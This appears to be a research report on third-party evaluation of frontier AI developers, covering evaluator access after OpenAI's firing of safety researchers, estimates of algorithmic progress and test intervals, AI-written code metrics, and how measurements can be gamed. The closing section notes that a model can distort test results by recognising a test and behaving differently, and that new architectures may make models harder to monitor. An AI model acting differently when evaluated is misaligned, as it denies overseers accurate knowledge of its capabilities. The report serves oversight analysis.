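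OpenAI maintains that it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. It described a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed in an open letter, according to a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It declined to discuss details and repeated that it was committed to embedding outside assessors.

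Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes that letter, in which the researchers wrote that they had followed the company's working norms and coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They denied being the source of a press report about new model designs. They also disclosed that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and told an executive about it.

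The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. Someone hiding a leak might use disappearing messages, but security-conscious people use them routinely too. OpenAI has not publicly said what information the three supposedly mishandled, and it may have good reasons for keeping a personnel matter private. The researchers may have broken a rule that nobody had explained clearly.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend on the answer. Staff at OpenAI saw a colleague whose duties included talking to evaluators lose his job and then say publicly that those conversations were the reason. Wang later wrote on X that she worried employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Evaluators can't easily detect such silence, because a frightened employee may look much like one with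 nothing to report in an interview.

### Protection, access and publication

Staff need to know in advance what they may tell an evaluator. Anthropic's rule is that employees should share information with METR unless it falls into an excluded category, such as model architecture. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo starts from a list of approved people, and the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. An employee who was not on the list therefore could not discuss a complaint about the company with the assessors without the company knowing. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Written rules would also help, as would a ban on punishing anyone who follows them in good faith.

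Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against rumours and misunderstandings. It can also let OpenAI keep an accurate but awkward statement out of a report by refusing to confirm it, although Apollo can disclose the refusal.

To measure the pace of progress, evaluators need at least the newest internal models, the company's compute and efficiency records, and the freedom to follow up on unexpected results. Anthropic understandably excluded model architecture from METR's access, since METR could not unlearn a valuable design. But the researchers OpenAI fired had been warning that new architectures could make models both more capable and harder to monitor. An evaluator who can't see the architecture might learn of such a change only from its effects.

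Publication rights determine how useful an evaluator's work is to outsiders. METR was free to disclose whether its conclusions about Anthropic depended on redacted evidence. Without that right, readers would not have known that the redacted evidence mattered. They still could not judge that evidence themselves. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see the full report, which would let someone other than METR and Anthropic examine the evidence without giving it to competitors.

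Access rules cannot make an evaluator independent of a company that can choose a different evaluator next time. Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own evaluators, and METR's access depends on their cooperation. METR takes no payment from them for its assessments, but it acknowledged in May that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. During the Anthropic investigation, the company offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who declined it. METR has since changed its policy to require an employee in that position to withdraw from the project.

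## How far capability can move between two tests

Even a fully independent evaluator's finding goes out of date, and how soon depends on how fast models improve. A developer can make its best model more capable by training with more computation, or by finding methods and data that produce a better model from the same computation. It can also train a finished model further, give it new tools, or let it use more computation on each problem, for example by trying many answers and picking the best. A large pretraining run takes months, but a developer can change a model's tools or computation limit in a day.

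### How fast training methods improve

Most estimates of progress in training methods measure the yearly gain in compute efficiency. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They took an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and training data, and added terms for improvements in methods over time. They estimated that the computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is roughly a threefold gain a year.

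That estimate covers only pretraining, and growth in computation contributed even more to progress than better methods did. Ho and colleagues also warn that their approach is unreliable for short periods, which is a serious limitation here because the question is what happens in three or six months.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses benchmark scores instead. It examines three families of Meta's Llama models to see how much capability rises with computation when the training recipe stays the same, and attributes the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. Its central estimate is a sixfold gain a year, with a plausible range from one (no gain) to 50. One family alone implied a fourfold gain, and another a twentyfold gain.

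The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a quick analysis by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, the researcher tracked the least computation any model had needed to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was almost 60-fold.

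Results for single levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic thought this spread suggested the method was unreliable and suspected that two inefficient models accounted for the result. Leaving them out lowered the average to 44 but did not change the median. The researcher expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

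These figures describe how quickly other developers catch up. Once a leading company has built a model, its rivals know the goal is reachable and can train smaller models on the leader's outputs. The leader has no better model to copy, so its own best model may improve much more slowly. Catch-up matters more for the rule some developers use to exempt smaller training runs from full testing. If the cut-off is a tenth of the computation used to train today's best model, and the computation needed to match that model falls 16-fold a year, an exempt model could match it in about ten months.

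Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and offers a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That guess includes post-training, which the published estimates mostly leave out because companies disclose so little about it. Amodei's guess in 2025 was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

### From a yearly rate to a test interval

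Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. The time it takes to grow fourfold, the trigger for testing in Anthropic's early policies, is:

months to a fourfold gain = 12 × ln 4 ÷ ln g

The table applies this to the main estimates, assuming that the amount of actual computation stays the same.

| Gain a year (g) | Source | Time to a fourfold gain | Gain in six months | Time to a fourfold gain if the pace doubles |
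|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 15 months | 1.7 times | Under 8 months |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9 months | 2.4 times | Under 5 months |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 6 months | 4 times | 3 months |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 4 months | 7.7 times | 2 months |

Doubling the pace of progress, as in the example from Anthropic's policy, squares the yearly factor g. A factor of 3 becomes 9, and the time to a fourfold gain falls from 15 months to under 8. The time to any given gain halves, because the logarithm of g² is twice the logarithm of g.

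Leading developers also keep adding computation, which shortens all these times. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training computation for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year and quadruples in less than seven months. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, effective compute quadruples in about five months.

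The capability scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lead to a similar estimate. The best score rose by about 0.55 units a year, and the Llama data imply that quadrupling computation adds about 0.23 units. The best score would therefore take about five months to rise by that amount. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, released four months apart, also differ by 0.23 units. By the paper's rough conversion, a gain of that size slightly more than doubles a model's time horizon.

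At that rate, effective compute would slightly more than double between quarterly tests and grow about 26-fold between yearly ones. Quarterly testing therefore looks reasonable for a model well below a threshold, and yearly testing looks too slow for almost any leading developer.

Developers also need to choose a baseline for measuring effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues show that the efficiency gain of the same series of models can grow by 63% a year when measured against one older design and not at all when measured against another. For a testing rule, the natural baseline is the last fully evaluated model.

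### Gains that need no new pretraining run

The estimates above say little about improvements to a finished model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as tool use, better prompts and scaffolding, which is software that organises a model's work and passes information between copies of it. They expressed each improvement as the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect:

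compute-equivalent gain = computation needed to match the improved model without the technique ÷ computation used to train the model

In one case, researchers trained a fairly small model to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It then scored higher than GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore more than 20, and the extra training used about 0.1% as much computation as the smaller model's original training.

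Most of the techniques improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would, so a single one could exceed a fourfold trigger. Better pretraining methods would take almost 18 months to produce a fivefold gain at a rate of threefold a year. However, many of the gains from these techniques apply only to particular tasks. For example, giving a model a calculator does not make it better at biology. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and did not have high confidence in any single estimate.

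Developers cannot estimate the combined gain from several improvements simply by multiplying the separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements to pretraining, the total gain was 7.9-fold, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7-fold. Techniques applied after training may overlap in the same way.

A good full evaluation already includes many of these techniques. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) accepts that developers test models with strong scaffolding but objects to when they test. Developers mostly reassess a model after a training event, such as a finished post-training run. If someone rewrites the scaffolding a month later, the system may become more capable without triggering another test.

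A model's score can differ greatly between two tests even if the model has not changed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. A developer whose last test resembled the weaker setup could badly underestimate what the model can do.

Newer models may depend less on elaborate scaffolding. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that a hand-designed search procedure still helped weaker models with machine-learning engineering, but stronger ones did as well or better in a plain session. It suggests this is because post-training now teaches models to work as agents. If so, more of the gain comes from training, and a developer can test for it then, provided its rules for when to test cover post-training.

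Running a model with more computation can improve its performance without further training. Davidson and colleagues describe a system that generates 100 solutions to a maths problem, rates them and submits the best. This improved performance by more than a 26-fold increase in training computation would, but it cost about 200 times as much to run. Few customers would pay that for routine work, though someone who had stolen the model might pay it for one important task. Testers can partly prepare for this by running the model with very large computing budgets. Davidson and colleagues also propose a safety buffer, much like the one Karnofsky describes.

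### The trend among released models

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to updated data, mostly from released models. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

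The long-term trend looks smooth, but progress was uneven from one quarter to the next. The best score rose only 1.5 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 in March 2023 (125.8) and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 (127.3). Between September and December 2024, OpenAI went from 136.4 with o1-mini to 142.3 with o1, a rise about four times as large in three months. In 2025, the leading models gained three to five points every three or four months.

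Small differences between quarters are hard to interpret because the scores are uncertain. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro, the highest-scoring model in the data, ran from 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than most of the quarterly changes in 2025. Early scores are even less certain. The interval for GPT-4 ran from 114.6 to 132.7.

Forecasting from the trend has worked fairly well so far. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that a forecast made in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's progress. That date was deliberately chosen to be difficult, because reasoning models were just arriving. The result is good evidence for scheduling tests by forecast, at least for general ability.

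### Did Mythos Preview break the trend?

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, partly from internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Its models had been improving by 15 to 16 points a year until Claude Mythos Preview scored well above that trend. In Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic fitted a trend that changed pace at a chosen model. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Claude Opus 4.6, though the second figure depends heavily on the difference between two models.

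On Anthropic's graph, Mythos Preview is roughly eight points above Opus 4.6. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken about six months, but Anthropic announced the two models two months apart.

Some evidence suggested a single jump. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. Mythos Preview was also reportedly larger than the Opus models, which fits Ord's point about larger training runs. Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale and got a less impressive rise, although at least one older model's score in his graph did not match the public figure. Anthropic credited the gains to human research but could not publish the details, and it did not know whether the faster pace would last.

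METR later found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled since October 2025, which fits the lower estimate much better than the higher one. The finding isn't fully independent evidence, because METR used the same index, but it covered several newer models. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so its score could not show how fast Anthropic's best model was improving.

Even a single jump matters for the timing of tests. A developer relying on the old trend would have expected a gain of less than three points in those two months. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6. From then on, outsiders who treated the Opus 4.6 evaluation as a guide to the company's best model were out of date, and they did not find out until April.

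Only a few partners received Mythos Preview, so a chart of generally available models would have gone from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 without showing the jump. The public trend can therefore look steady while a company's internal models move well ahead of it. A forecast used to decide when to test internal models has to include their scores.

### When a forecast can replace frequent tests

A forecast works best when the model is far below a threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the yearly rise in capability at 0.45 to 0.67 units (95% confidence interval). If a dangerous ability appeared to be a full unit away, capability rising at the fastest rate in that interval would reach it in about 18 months, or nine if the pace doubled. A developer could reasonably wait several months before its next full round of tests. If the threshold were only 0.2 units away, those times would fall to less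 than four months and less than two, and the uncertainty in the scores could easily be as large as the gap.

Developers would also need to notice when the trend had changed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested this with simulated data and detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months under moderate noise. When no acceleration had happened, its method still reported one 38% of the time on average. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught them all, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. In the table's row for a 16-fold yearly gain, a doubled pace brings another fourfold gain in three months, about as long as detection takes.

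Progress in training methods may also come in bursts. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that 88% of the efficiency gains they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes became more valuable as training runs grew. An important discovery can therefore look modest in small experiments until a company uses it in a large run. However, Gundlach and colleagues ran only very small experiments themselves and had to extrapolate a long way to reach the scale of modern models.

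A forecast would miss this kind of jump, but catching it wouldn't necessarily require weekly testing. A company knows when it is starting a large training run, so it can schedule tests during the run and before staff use the model. Regular short tests are more useful afterwards, when post-training, new tools and larger computing budgets may change what staff can do with the model.

Forecasts of general ability can also miss sudden gains in a particular skill. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each model a single score, and that score underestimated some Claude models on coding while overestimating several on a test involving images. A developer could predict its next model's overall score correctly and still be surprised by how well it hacks. The developer would have to directly test any ability that is already close to its threshold.

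## Whether AI-written code is a sign of faster progress

A developer that wants to notice research speeding up before it shows in test scores could start by tracking how much of its code AI writes. Software companies keep a dated record of every code change, so they can easily measure the weekly share of AI-authored commits, which are changes that an AI system wrote and the company merged into its code. Several companies publish figures on AI-written code, and those figures have risen steeply.

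### How a log attributes code to AI

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual steps from writing code to releasing it. A developer bundles related edits into a commit with a short description. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, which invites colleagues to inspect the changes. Once they approve it, someone merges the changes into the main version of the code. The team may later package that version as a release for people to use.

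AI agents often leave traces along the way. OpenAI's Codex puts its name in the label of the branch it works on, GitHub's agent opens pull requests from its own account, and a commit's description can list an AI system as co-author. Some companies use their own tags. The software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* puts a "created-by-ai" label on pull requests and also has records of how many lines its coding tools wrote. Where there are no tags, researchers can train a classifier to recognise AI-written code, as Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) did in *Who is using AI to code?*

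These methods can give different counts for the same piece of work. Suppose Claude writes 100 lines and an engineer rewrites 40 of them before merging. If the whole pull request is labeled as AI-written, all 100 lines count as AI's, while a line-by-line count gives 60. If the engineer had copied the code from a chat window and committed it under their own name, the log might attribute no lines to AI. Anthropic acknowledges gaps in its attribution, but *When AI builds itself* doesn't explain how the company counts lines that people have edited.

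AI's share of code also depends on whether it is measured in commits or lines. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, found that commits involving agents were larger than those by people alone. If AI writes 50 commits of 150 lines each and people write 50 commits of 50 lines each, AI writes half the commits but three quarters of the lines.

A company also has to decide which code to count. Researchers write many scripts that they run once and never merge. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it applied to many teams but not uniformly. Ryan Greenblatt disputed this in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He estimated that AI wrote about half of the merged code, and probably closer to 90% of all code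 that was useful at all, including single-use scripts. His estimate relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff.

### The published figures

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. AI generated 25% of Google's new code in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) adds that engineers had approved this code.

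Individual engineers report even higher shares. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, claims AI wrote all of his code. The table shows how much the definitions vary.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | Lines merged into Anthropic's production code that it can attribute to Claude | Anthropic |
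| 90% or more | Anthropic's code including scripts and experiments, as its leaders estimate it | Anthropic |
| 75% | New code at Google that AI generated and engineers approved | Kanchwala |
| 100% | One engineer's own code | Nolan |
| About 90% | Pull requests with an AI label at one software company, April 2026 | He and colleagues |
| 17% | Merged pull requests with traceable AI use in the public code of 224 organisations with AI projects | *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* |
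| 29% | Python functions by US developers on GitHub that a classifier judged AI-written | Daniotti and colleagues |

Anthropic's figure is not evidence that it has automated more of its work than Google has. Google doesn't make clear whether "AI-generated" includes short suggestions that an engineer accepted while typing. The share of Anthropic's code not written by AI includes code that ordinary software generated, so people typed less than 20% of the total.

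### Why more code need not mean more progress

Coding is only part of research. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job:

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ (share of work not sped up + share sped up ÷ its speed-up)

If coding is 40% of a 100-hour project and becomes ten times faster, the project takes 64 hours, which is about 1.6 times faster overall. Making coding 100 times faster would save less than four more hours, because the other 60 hours of work would remain.

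This calculation assumes that people do the same mix of work as before. In that case they would finish 1.6 times as many projects and merge about 1.6 times as much code, but Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much. Either they now use extra code in place of other work, for example by running more experiments instead of thinking longer about each one, or much of the new code is longer or less useful than the old.

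Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR giving his own opinion, tried to work out how much faster the eightfold increase made Anthropic's researchers. His simplest model allows extra code to substitute partly for other work, with diminishing returns:

gain in research output = (gain in code output)^(share of time once spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the gain is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa then allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowered the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7.

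AI may also use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa considered a middle value of 1.83, which would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold and the gain in research output to around twofold. But he doubted that wordiness explained most of the increase, because code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, even though AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

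When AI makes code easier to write, people also build things they would otherwise have skipped. Kwa's examples from METR include making a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. An engineer who still writes 100 useful lines a day, and has AI add 900 that nobody needed, will be logged as 90% automated with ten times the output.

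Some of this extra work is valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have been done. The fixes made the company's system more reliable, but they do not amount to four years of research done in a month.

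Kwa settled on a productivity gain of about 2.5 times. His colleague Nate Rush thought Kwa had concluded too much from one metric. Rush suggested that AI's code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value, leaving about 2.5 times as much useful code. In Kwa's simplest model, that would make researchers only about 1.6 times as productive. The same eightfold increase in code therefore supports quite different conclusions, depending on assumptions that no one can check from a commit log.

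### What studies of developers found

The best way to find out whether AI speeds people up is to choose at random which tasks they may use it on. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this with 16 developers and 246 tasks in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers had an average of five years' experience on their projects. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

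That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models. The gap between the developers' impressions and what happened is still a reason to be careful with staff surveys.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten who had taken part before, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. Among the 47 new recruits, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

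METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. This kind of trial gets harder to run as AI gets more useful, so companies may have to rely more on observational records, including commit logs.

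He and colleagues used such records to follow 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, their company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. AI-labelled pull requests went from almost none to about 90% of the total. Over roughly the last year of that period, pull requests per active developer about doubled, from 21 to 44 a month, far short of the tenfold rise someone might have expected if they took the 90% to mean that people were doing a tenth of the work.

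Some of the doubling may also have had other causes. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate was that AI had raised output 1.46-fold by April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

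Output grew slowly. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and took about nine months to double. The effect was much larger in newer code (44%) than in code from before 2022 (12%, which could have been chance). Pull requests got bigger, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company was close to an ideal case, with no limits on spending on AI tools, so its gains probably exceed the industry average.

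Reviewers struggled to keep up as the company's total number of pull requests tripled and the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. It is some reassurance that developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects and more gradual damage to the code.

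*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found a similar decline in the public code of AI developers, where human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other changes. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads proposed changes before anyone merges them. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Automated review helps clear the queue of changes awaiting review, but a count of merged code doesn't measure whether people understood the changes.

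Demirer and colleagues used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from exactly a year earlier. They chose the earlier group because many developers in the same period might have been using AI without leaving a trace. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits by 180%.

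AI's effect on output was smaller for measures closer to a finished product. Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but only 1.3 times as many releases. The number of new apps in major app stores also rose, but total use of new apps did not. Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and launch what AI writes, and extra code is a poor substitute for that effort.

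This is a problem for Kwa's calculation, which assumes that researchers use their time well and so wouldn't produce eight times as much code unless it were worth having. Demirer and colleagues' data suggest that the amount of code can grow enormously while finished output barely changes. However, a release may contain more than it used to, and AI research differs from making apps. Its main product is a trained model, and a script that nobody releases can lead to a discovery. The study is better evidence that gains shrink between the code and the final product than of how much they shrink at Anthropic.

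### How much faster are Anthropic's staff?

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. In the model's system card, Anthropic called this consistent with its own experience, but estimated that doubling overall progress this way would require an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than it was seeing.

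Greenblatt disagreed with both parts in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He thought a true fourfold gain was very unlikely, but that the company would already be close to doubling its progress if staff had achieved one.

Greenblatt's objection to the poll depends on what "four times as productive" means. Suppose an engineer's work last week would have taken four weeks without AI. The engineer might have chosen that work because AI made it easy, and without AI might have done something shorter and nearly as useful. Greenblatt prefers to ask how much faster all employees would have to work at everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to be just as well off without AI. He guessed about 1.55 times, with low confidence.

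To get from faster staff to faster progress, Greenblatt reasons that research also needs computation for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't supply. He also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which don't speed up just because staff do. With the same amount of computation, his rough formula is:

speed of overall progress = ⅔ × (speed-up of staff)^0.55 + ⅓

The table applies it to the figures in the dispute.

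| Speed-up of staff | Where the figure comes from | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess | About 1.2 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's estimate for researchers | About 1.4 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff poll | About 1.75 |
| 5.3 | What the formula requires for a doubling | 2 |
| 40 | Ten times the poll's figure | About 5.4 |

The last row is only a rough guide, since Greenblatt trusts the formula only for speed-ups below about 30. He is also unsure of the exponent and finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. With 0.7, staff would need to work 3.7 times as fast to double progress, and with 0.3 they would need to work 21 times as fast, which is still well short of 40. He mentions another model, from the AI Futures Project, in which doubling progress would require a speed-up of about eight. Anthropic may have a different model, or it may have meant that its poll would have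 to show a speed-up of about 40 before progress had really doubled, which would imply that it did not take the poll's numbers literally.

In June, Anthropic clarified that the question had asked about the kinds of projects employees would have worked on anyway, which partly addresses the problem of people choosing easier work. It also accepted that the true gain was probably somewhat less than fourfold, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers can overestimate AI's help. Anthropic still found it plausible that many of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster, which is more than Greenblatt thought likely.

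METR's later investigation narrows the gap a little. If AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate by October, Greenblatt's formula would imply that AI had sped up staff by a factor of about 3.7. By then, staff in informal polls were reporting a factor of about 12. The comparison is loose, because METR measured the rise in test scores and Greenblatt's formula concerns progress more generally.

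### What a commit log can show

A log is most useful for comparing a company with its own past. Lines of code per engineer at Anthropic stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. They rose faster in 2026 as models began working alone for longer. Output per engineer more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when staff began using Mythos Preview. Before Anthropic published the model's system card in April, someone watching a weekly count would have had good reason to ask what had changed.

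The same jump could have meant that researchers were running more experiments or clearing a backlog of small fixes, or that the new model wrote longer code. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index and records of how researchers spend their time would help to separate these explanations.

As with the index, a change in record-keeping could change the trend even if the work stayed the same. The company could guard against this by using the old and new counting rules side by side for a few months. It could also report merged code and one-off scripts separately, and publish the share of changes that people reviewed.

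AI's share of the code also has little room to rise at a company where it is already above 80%. The amount of code per engineer has no such limit, but wordy and unnecessary code can inflate it more easily, as can staff whose managers reward them for a higher figure.

AI's share of code can also rise long before output does. In *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the published dataset for the GitHub classifier study, AI wrote 29% of US Python functions, but the estimated increase in code contributions was only 3.6%. At the company with the doubling target, each developer's gains kept growing for months after they started using AI. A sharp rise in AI's share may therefore be an early sign of later gains, or people may be using AI for work they could have done almost as quickly themselves. To find out which, a company has to measure what its research produces, for example by tracking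 compute efficiency.

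## Which signals can be gamed, and by whom

A company can often influence figures such as commit counts or compute efficiency without falsifying anything. A model can also distort a test's results by recognising the test and behaving differently. Some measures become unreliable without any dishonesty, because people have started to aim for them.

### What a company can do to its own readings

A company can choose which snapshot to test. If five late snapshots were equally capable and would each average 60 on a quick test, with random error that has a standard deviation of four points, the lowest of the five readings would average about 55. With a tripwire at 58, as in the earlier example, at least one reading would fall below it 84% of the time, and a company that reported only that reading would appear to have no reason to act. Anthropic avoided this problem in Mythos Preview's automated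 biology tests by reporting the highest score from any snapshot. Similarly, a company that tests just before a round of post-training will miss whatever that round adds.

Weak elicitation is harder to spot because it is work left undone. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, METR's Lawrence Chan thought in January 2025 that developers were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores as evidence that their models were safe. A team that relies on low scores has little reason to keep looking for a prompt or tool that would raise them, and it can underestimate a model just by stopping once the result is reassuring.

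Training a model on test material usually raises its score. A company might therefore welcome such training on a coding benchmark it advertises, but it would have no reason to want a higher score on a test of weapons knowledge.

A company can game measures of the research process by relabeling who wrote a piece of code or changing the rule for counting it. Suppose AI wrote 8,500 of a month's 10,000 commits, a share of 85%. If the company started counting a commit as human whenever an engineer edited a line of it, 1,000 commits might change category. The AI share would then drop to 75%, although the work was the same.

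An outsider who doubts a test result can run the test again with better prompts, as long as the company provides the model. An outsider who doubts a process measure needs the original logs and the counting rule used at the time, because nobody can rerun last month's research. Selective redaction can block both checks. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic, for example, can't tell whether the redacted evidence supports the same conclusion as the rest.

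### Why the motive can reverse

Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong results on AI research tasks for marketing and recruitment, and perhaps to leave out weak ones. A company about to sell shares also has a reason to impress investors. But once a high figure would bring restrictions, the company has a reason to make it look low, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention.

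Some measurements can give a company unwelcome results whichever way they turn out. For example, Chan and colleagues propose comparing AI working alone with teams of people and AI. If the mixed teams do much better, that undermines claims that the company's agents can work by themselves. If AI does better alone, the public may worry about unemployment or about research accelerating out of control.

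The bias is hard to correct because the same company may exaggerate automation to customers and understate it to a regulator, so outsiders can't just discount every figure. An easy check is to compare what the company tells each audience. For example, outsiders could compare the warning about acceleration in Anthropic's stock-market filing with its August Risk Report, which METR thought understated the pace. A difference would not prove that Anthropic had slanted either document, since the two may describe different months.

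Capability tests pose the same problem when an ability is both useful and dangerous. A high score for finding software flaws attracts customers who want to fix them, but may also require the developer to restrict the model.

### Goodhart's law and the SWE-bench audits

Pachocki's proposed limits on perplexity could be subject to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. If developers agreed to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.7, a company at 0.71 would have good reason to invest in post-training, which can make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Even if the company reported perplexity honestly, the reading would stay the same while the model improved.

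SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard measure of coding ability. Each problem comes from a real issue in a public project. The model changes the code without seeing the tests, and it succeeds only if the new code passes all of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

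Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Many tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a specific function name. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

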